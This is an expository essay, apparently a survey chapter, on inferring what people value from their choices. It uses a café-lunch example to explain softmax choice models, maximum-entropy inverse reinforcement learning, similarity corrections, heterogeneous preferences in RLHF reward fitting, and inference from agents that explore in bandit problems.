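Error and hidden reasons can lead to the same formula and therefore the same estimate of d, so the ten lunches cannot show which explanation is right. But the explanations have different implications for what would be good for the diner. Suppose an assistant offers to book café A every day. If d is 0.85 and the lunches at B were mistakes, the diner loses an average of 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.25, per lunch, and the assistant would prevent all of that loss. If the diner had good reasons for going to B, the assistant would do harm, because a diner who picks the better café each day gets an average of ln(1 + e^(−d)), or about 0.36, more per lunch than one who always eats at A.

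Some records do rule out hidden reasons. Suppose the diner picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 80 per cent of the time when only those two cafés are open. On any given day, the diner's ranking of the three cafés can agree with at most two of those three orderings, so the three probabilities cannot add up to more than 2, but here they add up to 2.4. McFadden gives the general form of this test, which applies whatever distribution the hidden parts have, provided that it does not depend on which cafés are open.

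### Matching averages and assuming nothing more

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) derived softmax without a noise term in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to infer drivers' preferences from their routes. Each route has a list of feature counts f, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and its reward is the weighted sum θ·f, where θ is the vector of reward weights.

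Abbeel and Ng had proposed looking for a plan with the same average feature counts as the agent's behaviour. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, such a plan earns the same average reward as the agent, whatever the weights are. But many mixtures of paths have the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy. They argue that choosing any other would mean preferring some paths to others without evidence from the averages.

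The calculation is short. The observer maximises −Σ P(ζ) ln P(ζ) over all distributions on paths ζ, subject to two conditions: the probabilities sum to 1, and the expected feature counts equal the observed ones. Attaching a multiplier θ_k to each feature's condition and setting the derivative to zero gives ln P(ζ) = θ·f_ζ + constant, so

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f_ζ) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. The reward weights are the multipliers. In the café record, the only feature is whether the lunch was at A, its average is 0.7, and the multiplier that reproduces this average is 0.85, the same as the maximum-likelihood estimate. The two methods always agree, because the likelihood is also highest where the model reproduces the observed averages.

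Jeon and colleagues also maximised entropy in their argument from satisficing, but they started from known values and a known average loss. Ziebart and colleagues start from features and infer the weights. In their version, entropy measures how little the observer assumes, and the agent need not care about it.

Matching drivers' feature averages is enough for an observer who only wants to imitate them, even if they do not choose by softmax. A plan with the same averages does as well as the drivers do by their own standards, on the same roads. But the inferred weights depend on the rule used to pick among the distributions that match those averages. The averages in a finite record are also only estimates. Ziebart and colleagues cite Dudík and Schapire's result that allowing for this uncertainty turns the problem into MAP estimation, with a penalty on the absolute size of each weight.

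### Whole paths and single actions

Ramachandran and Amir applied softmax to each action, whereas Ziebart and colleagues applied it to whole paths. Suppose three equally good routes lead from home to town. One leaves by the north road and has no further junctions. The other two leave by the south road and split later. Softmax over single actions, with Q-values that assume the driver chooses optimally afterwards, gives the two roads equal probability at the first junction. The northern route therefore gets 50 per cent and each southern route gets 25 per cent. Softmax over paths gives each route a probability of one third.

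The path model can also run one junction at a time. The driver then takes the south road two times in three, because that road's value is the smoothed maximum of the values of the two routes beyond it, which is ln 2 higher than either value.

Ziebart and colleagues object that the action model assigns probabilities separately at each junction. Two equally good routes can therefore have different probabilities, the best route need not be the most probable, and the predictions can change when the driver makes the same trip in reverse. With one northern route and two southern ones, these are defects if all three routes are distinct. But if the southern routes differ only in which side of a small park they pass, a driver who is indifferent between north and south would probably go north about half the time, as the action model predicts.

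The 2008 path model also mishandles actions with random outcomes. It weights an action by the average of the exponentiated rewards that could follow. If an agent chooses between a sure reward of 2 and an even chance of 4 or nothing, the average rewards are equal, but e⁴ is so large that the model gives the gamble a probability of 79 per cent. An observer using this model who saw an agent split its choices evenly would wrongly conclude that it disliked gambling. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, a follow-up by Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, replaces this approximation with a formula that averages over outcomes before exponentiating, which makes the two options equally likely.

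### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

This problem hardly arises on the road network, where a turn leads reliably to the next street. Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS data from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Their model of the roads around Pittsburgh had over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 possible transitions, and it used 22 features to describe each route by its road types, speeds, numbers of lanes and turns. They split the data into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They then fitted the feature weights on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested the model on the other 7,403.

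Each method had to predict the route of a test trip from only its start and end. One competitor chose the fastest route. Another, maximum margin planning, looks for weights under which the demonstrated route scores better than the alternatives by a clear margin. The researchers used the third, softmax over single actions, both to find the most probable route and to supply weights for finding the best-scoring one.

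| Method | Distance shared with the true route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability of the true route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Softmax over actions, most probable route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Softmax over actions, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Softmax over paths | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

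The path model did best on every measure, by a statistically significant margin. Most of the improvement over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' costs at all, since the action model's weights gained five of the six percentage points. The path model's advantage is clearer in the last column, where a difference of 1.06 means it gave the true route nearly three times the probability on a typical trip.

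The follow-up paper notes that people may act on information that the learner cannot observe. When the model also took into account the time of day, accidents, roadworks and congestion, its predicted routes shared 82.6 per cent of their distance with the true routes and closely matched 61 per cent of trips. The fastest-route method scored almost the same as before, so the test had probably not become easier. Some of what had looked like randomness in the drivers' choices was a response to traffic.

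### The red bus and the blue bus

The problem with the park arises because Luce's rule implies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged. In the usual counterexample, which appears in TU Berlin's *Discussion of modeling assumptions*, the options are a car, a red bus and a blue bus, and the two buses offer exactly the same service.

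Suppose a traveller can go by car or by blue bus, and takes each half the time. A red bus then starts to run on the same route. The traveller has no new reason to leave the car at home, so we would expect the car to keep its half and the buses to share the rest, a quarter each. Softmax, fitted to the earlier choices between car and blue bus, predicts a third for each of the three.

Inferring values from choices goes wrong too. An observer who sees shares of a half, a quarter and a quarter finds odds of two to one for the car over either bus. With β = 1, softmax then implies that the car is worth ln 2, or about 0.69, more than a bus, even though the car ties with a bus when only one is on offer. If the company ran ten colours of bus, the inferred advantage would be ln 10, or about 2.3, because it depends on the number of colours.

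McFadden tells the same story about a pony and two bicycles, and credits the objection to Gerard Debreu. The fault lies in the random utility derivation of softmax, which assumes that the hidden parts of the options' values are independent. Whatever makes the traveller want a bus today, perhaps a wish to read on the way, raises the value of both buses. Switching from Gumbel to independent normal noise would not help, because if three options have the same V, and their hidden parts are independent and share one distribution, each must be chosen a third of the time by symmetry. McFadden concludes that no rule can avoid the problem if it uses only the options' average values and ignores how similar they are. *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice* (Wise and Hausman, 1978) offered an early alternative, a probit model that allows the hidden parts to be correlated.

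### Counting similar options together

For a robot watching a person move, nearly every option is a red bus. The person could have followed any of countless paths, most of them almost identical to some others. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, keep the softmax formula but divide each path's weight by the amount of company it has:

P(ζ) ∝ exp(R(ζ)) / Σ s(ζ, ζ′).

R is the reward, and s measures how close two paths are in their features. The sum runs over all available paths, including ζ. If s is 1 for identical options and 0 for different ones, the car's sum is 1 and each bus's is 2, so the car gets a share of a half and each bus gets a quarter. For real paths, s decreases smoothly with distance, at a rate that the observer estimates from the spread of the paths.

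In a test of this model, called LESS, 77 people recruited online chose a route around an obstacle on a grid. One group could pass on the left or the right by equally short routes, and 47.5 per cent went left. The other group had the same left-hand route and three similar right-hand ones. Softmax predicted that 23 per cent of this group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5 per cent. In fact, 41 per cent did.

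That result is clearer evidence against softmax than for LESS. The second group had only 37 people, so the true share could plausibly be between about 25 and 56 per cent. The participants also favoured one of the three right-hand routes, which neither model predicted.

The correction changes what a robot learns from demonstrations. Softmax gives too little weight to a demonstrated path with many near-copies, because so many good alternatives compete with it, and too much weight to one in a sparsely populated region. In simulations, Bobu and colleagues found that inferences were better when they used the model that had generated the demonstrations, so the case for LESS depends on whether people choose the way it assumes.

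They also had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. The arm has too many possible paths to list, so the observer has to estimate the sum in the denominator from a random sample of them. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, the softmax posterior varied considerably more between samples than the LESS posterior did for samples of 100 paths or fewer. The difference disappeared with samples of 300 or more.

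LESS needs a measure of similarity that matches the person's. If the robot's features leave out a difference that a person sees between two routes, the robot will treat those routes as similar. LESS still beat softmax in a simulation with two such features missing, but Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that softmax could be the better model in the worst case, where the missing feature distinguishes every option from the others.

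### Why pairs are not enough

Another approach is to learn from the choices themselves which options have correlated values. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, study a probit model in which the values of all the options have a joint normal distribution with unknown averages and correlations. They prove that no number of comparisons between pairs is enough to learn the correlations.

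Choices between two options at a time cannot show that the values of the two buses are correlated. The traveller splits evenly between car and red bus, between car and blue bus, and between the two buses, just as they would if the three options were unrelated and had equal average value. But when all three are offered at once, the traveller takes the car half the time, instead of the third expected for unrelated options. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices of the best of three are enough to identify all the averages and correlations, up to an arbitrary zero and unit of value, and that the number of choices needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options.

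This matters for language models because developers usually train them on pairwise comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers at a time, the developer uses a softmax model to fit a reward function to their choices, and training then makes the language model more likely to give answers with high reward.

It is less clear how much is lost in practice. On artificial data with strong correlations and equal averages, the model trained on triples predicted a person's next choice 79 per cent of the time, while softmax did no better than a coin toss. On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, the two were usually within a percentage point or two of each other, because most of what could be predicted came from some items being more popular than others. Correlations mattered more for choosing a set of options. When the models were used to find the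 best two-item sushi menu, the softmax result was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to the same people. The correlated model's result was tuna and sea urchin, a divisive item whose fans tend not to care for tuna, and more people found a favourite on that menu.

### Many people, one set of values

The variation an observer cannot see may come from differences between the people choosing. McFadden points out that one person who draws a new utility function for each choice is formally equivalent to a population of people with different, fixed utility functions, each choosing once. A company that pools its customers' choices is therefore fitting the same model as the observer of the single diner. But some people in a population can lose every time, while one diner's good and bad days average out over a lifetime.

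Suppose that 60 per cent of diners value A over B by 2, and 40 per cent value B over A by 5. Each chooses by softmax with β = 1. The share of choices that go to A is

0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−5) = 0.528 + 0.003, or about 53 per cent.

A single softmax model fitted to these choices gives A a small advantage of about 0.12, although the average value gap is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, in favour of B. The results differ because the logistic curve is nearly flat at large gaps. B's supporters already choose B 99.3 per cent of the time, so even if their preference were ten times as strong, A would still get 53 per cent of the choices.

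Whether the average should decide is debatable. The larger gap may only mean that B's supporters choose more consistently. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, also warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Their own example, though, gives some support for using the average. A chatbot for college applicants learns from mostly well-off users to leave out information about grants for poorer students. The omission helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the minority.

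### What a single fitted reward measures

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a general account of what softmax recovers from pooled comparisons. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the fitted model, such as the person's identity, the day of the week or the person's criterion. In their model, everyone picks the better option given the context. They prove that if the comparisons cover all pairs equally, the fitted values rank the options by Borda count, which is the probability that an option beats a rival drawn at random from the set.

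This is because the best-fitting model, as in the café example, predicts as many wins for each option as that option had in the data. A higher fitted value means more predicted wins against the same rivals, so the option with more actual wins must get the higher value.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda count, an old voting rule, can pass over an option that would beat every other one head-to-head. Suppose 60 per cent of diners rank the cafés A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60 per cent of the time. B beats C every time and A 40 per cent of the time, an average of 70 per cent, so the fitted model puts B first. If C closes, the same diners appear to prefer A, though their tastes have not changed.

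The ranking also depends on which options the observer compares. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups and three answers. The first group values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the second at 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average. With unlimited data, the fitted model ranks the second answer highest when the third makes up 2 per cent of the answers sampled for comparison, but ranks the first highest when the third makes up 4 per cent.

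Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model fitted to pooled choices ranks options by their average value if the hidden parts are independent across options and all have the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution. Random utility started from this assumption. The 60/40 population violates it because the majority's preference is mild and the minority's is intense.

No method can always recover the average from anonymous comparisons. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the resulting loss when each person answers one comparison, choosing by softmax with values between 0 and 1. At β = 5, for any method there is some population in which the best option has about 2.5 times the average value of what the method selects. The paper describes the target of ordinary RLHF as a "mythical" user whose values best explain everybody's comparisons. When β is large,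 RLHF's worst-case ratio is at least about twice the lowest that any method can guarantee.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found that hidden context had a practical effect in a public dataset where labellers judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested the fitted rewards on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A reward fitted to the harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer higher 4 per cent of the time, and one fitted to the mixture did so 25 per cent of the time. To address this, they fit a distribution of values for each answer instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context matters. Scoring answers by the low end of one version of this distribution reduced the failures to 13 per cent but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points.

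### The sign estimator

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) trace the bias to how much each person influences the fit. When values are weighted sums of features and the feature differences between the options follow a normal distribution, the standard method recovers a weighted average of people's reward weights. Each person counts in proportion to p(1 − p), averaged over comparisons, where p is that person's probability of choosing the first option, so people who are surer of their answers count less. For example, p(1 − p) is 0.105 when the options differ in value by 2, but 0.0066, about one-sixteenth as much, when they differ by 5.

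Their estimator ignores how large each majority is. It chooses values that rank the two options the same way the person did in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of how far apart the values are. If tastes are symmetric around the average, with each person's departure from it matched by someone else's equal departure in the opposite direction, the majority in any pair favours the option with the higher average value, and the estimator recovers the correct ranking. It does not recover the size of the gaps, and its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, slower than the usual square root.

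Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people. For each one, a language model was given a real person's survey answers and supplied the probability that this person would prefer one chatbot answer to another. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate the true average weights. The standard method's weights pointed 63 degrees away from the true average, and the sign estimator's pointed 41 degrees away. The sign estimator also reduced disagreements with the average preference from 12 to 8 per cent of pairs. Tastes in this population were not symmetric, so the method tolerates some departure from its assumption. But it fails in the 60/40 population, where 53 per cent of choices favour A and the sign estimator picks A as well.

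Getting B right requires more than one anonymous choice per person. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, also use the time each choice took. A more direct solution is to ask each diner enough questions to estimate their individual gap, then average the gaps. Shirali and colleagues show that even two comparisons per person allow a partial correction. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeated comparisons are needed to rank options by average value, and notes that repeated answers from one user can be hard to get. Combining those answers also assumes that the person's tastes did not change between questions.

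## Variation as exploration: the agent is still finding out what it likes

Perhaps the diner is new to the area and had never eaten at either café. A newcomer has to try both to find out which is better, so some lunches will be at the worse one. On this view the three lunches at B were exploration, which means choosing an option to learn how good it is, rather than mistakes or responses to the weather. *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, a review, describes the same problem for somebody who moves to a new city. They may miss a better restaurant if they always go back to an early favourite, but they give up dependable meals if they never stop searching.

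### Trying both, then settling

Suppose the diary reads B A B A B A A A A A. The diner still went to A seven times and to B three times, so softmax choice with fixed values still gives a MAP estimate of 0.58. But the diner seems to have alternated for six days and then settled on A. If alternating was the plan from the start, the diner would have done it whatever the cafés were like, and those six lunches are no evidence of a preference. The last four are the choices of somebody who has tried both. With β = 1 for those four lunches and the same normal prior as before, the condition for the MAP estimate becomes

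4[1 − σ(d)] − d = 0.

Because the lunches at B no longer count as evidence against A, the estimate rises from 0.58 to 1.04, and the probability that the diner prefers A rises from 86 to 93 per cent.

This calculation treats the last four lunches as separate pieces of evidence, but they may amount to only one. Suppose the diner's enjoyment varies from lunch to lunch, and after three lunches at each café the diner compares the averages and always goes to the café with the higher one. That single comparison then decides all four later lunches. If enjoyment varies with a standard deviation of 1, the diner could easily have had an unlucky run at B, and the probability that A is really better is only 78 per cent. If the standard deviation is 0.25, the probability is 94 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much the diner learned from the first six lunches, which the diary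 does not record.

An observer may also see a plan where there was none. Seven As and three Bs can occur in 120 different orders, and someone who looks for a plan after reading the diary will find one for many of them.

### Bandits, regret and two ways to explore

Mathematicians study exploration through the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. An agent faces several options, each with an unknown average reward. At every step it picks one and sees only that option's reward. Its regret is how much less it earns in total, on average, than if it had always picked the best option. If A is better than B by 1, three lunches at B add 3 to the diner's regret.

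An agent that never explores may stay with the worse option for good, and its regret then grows in proportion to the number of choices. A no-regret learner is an agent whose regret grows more slowly than that, so its average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. But for any method, there are some sets of options on which regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of choices.

An upper-confidence rule achieves this slow growth. The agent adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's average reward so far and picks the option with the highest total. The margin shrinks each time the agent tries the option, so the agent keeps giving a neglected café another chance until it is confident that the café is worse.

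Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, uses chance instead. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the value of each option, draws one value at random from each distribution, and picks the option with the highest draw, so it picks A with the probability it assigns to A being the best.

A Thompson sampler appears to have a changing β to an observer who assumes softmax choice. Suppose the diner estimates that A is better by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. The diner then picks A 69 per cent of the time. Once further lunches have reduced the standard deviation to 0.25, the diner picks A 98 per cent of the time. An observer using β = 1 would infer a gap of 0.81 at first and 3.76 later, although the diner's estimate stayed at 0.5. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, note that softmax choice does not by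 itself model learning or exploration, and that it could describe exploration only if β grew without limit over time.

### When early luck persists

A learner's errors are often connected. Ramachandran and Amir ruled out this possibility by assuming that the agent does not explore. A diner who always goes to the café with the better average so far may have one bad lunch at B and never return. An observer who assumes softmax choice would count each later lunch at A as independent evidence that the diner prefers A, even though all of them follow from the same bad lunch.

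*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) examines what this means for a robot that tries to help. The robot sees which option a person asks for but not how much the person enjoys it, and it decides which option the person actually gets. If the person knows their own tastes and only makes random errors, the robot can choose whatever the person has asked for most often, and its total expected loss stays finite however long it runs. If the person is still learning, the same policy can fail permanently, and the paper constructs a case in which the robot and the person may both get stuck on the worse option. In the paper's simulations, a robot that allowed for learning usually first explored on the person's behalf, then watched what the person asked for, and then acted on what it had inferred.

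A person who follows the rule "win-stay, lose-shift" repeats a choice after a good outcome and switches after a bad one. The rule performs badly in the long run because the person leaves the better option after every bad outcome. But each choice reveals whether the previous outcome was good or bad. If the diner followed this rule, the diary shows that all three lunches at B were bad, that the first two at A were bad and that the next four at A were good. Only the last outcome is unknown. Chan and colleagues prove that, when outcomes are either good or bad, a robot helping such a person can do as well as the best possible learner that sees the rewards itself.

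### What an efficient learner leaves unknown

In 1998 Stuart Russell asked whether an observer could determine an agent's reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning". In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2022), Guo, Agrawal and colleagues study that question for bandits. In their "inverse bandit" problem, the observer sees every choice but none of the rewards, and tries to estimate each option's average reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the observer is assumed to know the best option's average because it can't be inferred from the choices.

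They prove a limit that holds for any learner and any method of estimation. Let N be the number of times the agent tries some inferior option, and E[N] its expected value. For a broad range of problems with yes-or-no rewards, there is a second, similar problem such that, in at least one of the two, the observer's average error about that option is at least

(1/16) · min(1/√E[N], 1).

The agent can't know more about an option than it has learned by trying it, and the observer sees even less. With 100 tries the limit is about 0.006, and halving it takes 400 tries.

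An efficient learner makes fewer tries than that. It drops a bad option early, and the number of times it goes back grows only with the logarithm of the record's length, so lengthening the record from a thousand choices to a million lowers the limit by only about 29 per cent. The observer learns more about the worse café from a diner who is slower to give up on it.

Even if an agent tries every option often, an observer can't tell how much the rewards differ when the timing of the tries doesn't depend on them. An agent that tries options at random for a fixed period and then commits to one shows which option did best, but not by how much. Counting the tries is not enough either. Efficient learners try an inferior option roughly (log T)/Δ² times, where T is the total number of choices and Δ is the gap in average reward, but the constant in front varies. Guo and colleagues show that an estimate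 of Δ based only on this count may not approach the true value, however long the record.

Their solution uses the moment at which the agent gives up on an option. The simplest case is an agent that tries all the remaining options in turn and drops one when its average falls too far behind the best. In the version with the least exploration, the required shortfall after t tries of each option is 2√(2 ln T / t). The difference in averages is below this threshold while the agent is still trying café B and has reached it when the agent drops B, so the observer can take the threshold at that moment as an estimate of the gap. With T = 10,000 choices, the estimate is about 0.50 if the agent drops B after 300 tries and about 0.25 if it drops B after 1,200.

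A similar calculation works for the upper-confidence rule, using the last time the agent switched from the inferior option back to the best one. In both cases the error is within a logarithmic factor of the theoretical limit, so the observer does nearly as well as someone who could see the rewards and average them.

Simulations agreed with the theory. With two options whose average rewards were 1 and 0.5, the squared error was inversely proportional to the learner's regret. Guo and colleagues also simulated a search for the best way to charge a battery, using lifetimes based on experimental data and a physical model. They could estimate how long batteries would last under each of 20 charging protocols from the order in which the search tested them, and the estimates improved as the search went on.

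The observer has to know the agent's rule, though, and assuming this is reasonable for an automated search but much less so for a diner. If the observer knows the kind of rule but not how wide its margins are, they can recover only the ratios between gaps, for instance that one café falls short of the best by twice as much as another. The scale of values is lost, as it is under softmax choice when β is unknown.

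Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider an observer who knows only that the agent is a no-regret learner. The observer can find the best option almost as well as the learner does by assuming that the learner's latest choice is the best. But no method is guaranteed to recover how large the values are. The observer can learn more if the learner chooses by softmax with a known, fixed β and its estimates gradually become accurate. Such a learner never stops choosing inferior options, so the frequencies of its later choices still give information about how far apart the values are.

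### Watching an agent improve

In a sequential problem, an observer can also compare how the agent behaves before and after it improves. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, model an agent that starts with some policy π₁, works out the long-run value Q of each action if it carried on with that policy, and then moves to a new policy by softmax:

π₂(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a)).

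(Their Q includes a bonus for keeping future choices varied.) The logarithm of the new policy gives Q, up to a constant in each state. An observer who knows both policies can then separate the immediate reward from what the agent would go on to earn under the old policy. One reward function that explains the change is

r(s, a) = (1/β) { ln π₂(a | s) + γ E[KL(π₁ ‖ π₂)] },

where γ is the discount factor and KL is a measure of how far the two policies differ in the next state, averaged over the states that might follow. This reward may differ from the true one, but only by a term that moves reward between successive states without changing which policy is best. For two ordinary cafés with no loyalty card, the second part is the same for both, and the formula reduces to the softmax estimate of the value gap.

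On a small grid with known policies, an agent that moved at random scored −19.7, and one improvement raised its score to 0.72. An agent trained on the reward inferred from that improvement scored 5.68, the best possible. Jacq and colleagues then gave the observer only samples of behaviour, 1,000 steps after each update, from learners that improved in different ways. Each time, the observer assumed the same kind of softmax improvement and used the wrong β.

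| How the learner improved | Learner's best score | Score of an agent trained on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement, as assumed | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer usually did better than the learner it had watched. The exception was Q-learning, although the difference there was smaller than the variation between runs. On three of four simulated robots, the observer's improvement over the learner's starting level was 40 to 54 per cent larger than the learner's own. On the fourth, a hopping robot, the observer did worse than the learner had at the start. Jacq and colleagues suspect that because the robot often fell over early in training, the observer took lying on the ground to be rewarding.

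*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) addresses the same problem for a learner that adjusts its policy parameters step by step, and looks for the reward that explains each adjustment. Both methods rely on many observations at each stage of learning, but a diner whose opinion changes after every lunch provides only one per stage.

### Beliefs about the cafés, or their values

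A learner acts on its current beliefs, which may be wrong. If the diner had three unlucky lunches at B, the diary reflects a low opinion of B, whatever B is really like. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) therefore try to recover the agent's beliefs. They argue that, without further information, the agent's choices can reveal only what it believes about the rewards.

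Their method applies to agents that choose at random with probabilities based on their estimates and uncertainty, approximately as in Thompson sampling. The agent picks option a with probability

q_a = v((μ_a − κ) / σ_a).

Here μ_a is the agent's current estimate of the option's value, σ_a is the standard deviation of its uncertainty about that value, and v is an S-shaped curve such as the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold κ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

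The observer works backwards. Applying the inverse of v to each probability gives z_a = (μ_a − κ)/σ_a, so μ_a = κ + σ_a z_a. When the observer subtracts one option's estimate from another's, κ cancels:

believed gap = σ_A z_A − σ_B z_B.

If the rewards are normally distributed with a known variance, σ_A and σ_B depend only on the agent's initial uncertainty and how often it has tried each option, so the observer can calculate them without seeing any rewards. Suppose the diner's initial uncertainty and the variation between lunches both have variance 1. After three lunches at each café, σ is 0.5 for both. If the diner now goes to A with probability 0.7, the normal curve gives z_A = 0.52 and z_B = −0.52, and the believed gap is 0.52. The answer depends on the exact rule, and the same probability would mean a believed gap of 0.37 for a diner who follows Thompson sampling itself.

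The calculation becomes unstable once the agent has nearly made up its mind. With both uncertainties at 0.5, the inferred gap changes with the estimated probability as follows.

| Estimated chance of A | Inferred gap |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.52 |
| 71% | 0.55 |
| 98% | 2.05 |
| 99% | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 |

An error of one percentage point matters about nine times as much near 98 per cent as near 70 per cent. At 100 per cent there is no finite estimate. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the steps where the agent did not pick its most frequent choice and where both options met a minimum probability. A higher minimum makes each estimate more reliable but leaves fewer steps.

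The observer also needs to know the agent's choice probabilities, which a single choice does not reveal. Petriconi and colleagues mostly consider an agent that updates its beliefs only after a batch of choices, so its probabilities stay fixed within the batch and the observer can estimate them by counting. In simulations with four options and 20,000 choices, batches of 500 to 2,000 worked, and larger ones generally gave smaller errors. They also tried counting over the last 20, 50 or 100 choices of an agent that updates continually, but they have no guarantee that this works.

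When the simulated agent followed the assumed rule and the observer knew the exact probabilities, the method recovered the believed gaps almost perfectly. It was less accurate for agents that followed the three other exploration rules tested, of which Thompson sampling gave the smallest errors with two or four options. The main error measure averages over all steps and counts unused ones as zero, so it falls as the agent settles down, even when the error on the steps used has levelled off. With eight options, very few steps qualified for use, and the researchers warn against reading the low average error there as better inference.

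These results are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues, who also start from what the agent believes about an option when it stops choosing that option. In a long record, an agent that has tried the option many times will have a nearly correct belief, so an estimate of the belief is also an estimate of the value. In a short record, the belief and the value can differ widely. An observer predicting where the diner will go tomorrow needs to estimate the diner's beliefs, while an assistant trying to improve the diner's lunches needs to estimate the values, and might suggest one more visit to B.

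*Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) tries to estimate both. It models the agent's beliefs as a normal distribution that the agent updates by Bayes' theorem after each reward. The method alternates between two steps. The first estimates the true reward weights and the agent's starting beliefs, and the second reconstructs how those beliefs changed. The task is easier in laboratory experiments because the researcher also sees the rewards. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (Zhu, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard model, in which each reward moves the estimated value of an option by a fraction called the learning rate, and the agent chooses by softmax. The researcher fits the learning rate, the person's sensitivity to reward and the changing values all at once.

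### How people explore

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of exploration. In directed exploration, people favour an option because they know little about it. In random exploration, they choose more erratically, so they sometimes try options they would otherwise pass over. Wilson and colleagues devised the horizon task to separate the two, and concluded in *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014) that people can adjust both.

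In this task, people play many games with two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. The experimenter dictates the first four plays of each game, then allows one free choice in short games or six in long ones. Exploring is worthwhile only if people can use what they learn in later choices, so researchers compare the first free choice in short and long games. When the dictated plays were split three to one, directed exploration means choosing the less-played machine more often in long games than in short ones. When they were split evenly, both machines are equally unfamiliar, and random exploration means choosing the machine with the lower average so far more often in long games.

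Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, found both effects again in 65 students. They had excluded another 15 for poor performance, but including them did not change the main results. In their model, a person compares the machines by

ΔR + A·ΔI + b + noise,

where ΔR is the difference in average reward so far, ΔI shows which machine the person knows less about, A is an information bonus and b is a preference for the left or right side. The noise follows a logistic distribution, so this is softmax choice with two added terms. Both the information bonus and the noise were larger in long games.

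Other work suggests that the two kinds of exploration are partly separate. According to *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex*, this region at the front of the brain has a causal role in directed but not random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* finds that how people value delayed rewards is related only to directed exploration. *Learning the value of information and reward over time* finds that exploration depended on overall reward as well as the number of choices still to come. When rewards were high overall, people did less directed exploration and more random exploration.

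Wang and Wilson also tested whether random exploration is random. They showed participants each set of dictated plays twice, several minutes apart, without telling them. If somebody picks the lower machine 30 per cent of the time purely by chance, the two answers should differ in 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42 per cent, of the pairs. If something in the plays determines the choice, the answers should always match. The participants fell in between. Wang and Wilson estimate that the plays account for at least 14 per cent of the variability, with an interval from 5 to 29 per cent. The rest may come from chance or from causes they did not record, such as where people were looking. Some apparent exploration may therefore come from causes that the observer cannot see, as in random utility.

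### One person, several values of β

In Wang and Wilson's model, more noise affects choices in the same way as a lower weight on reward, so it amounts to a lower β. Within the same half-hour, a person therefore has a higher β when making a single choice than when making the first of six. A diner should choose between the cafés more consistently on the last day of a job than on the first, even if their opinion of the cafés hasn't changed. An observer who assumes the same β for both days would conclude that the diner's preference had grown stronger.

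A β measured from isolated choices on tasks with known rewards will be too high for situations in which people are still exploring, and Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Even with a better value of β, an observer whose model lacks an information bonus will take a visit to an unfamiliar café as evidence that the diner likes it.

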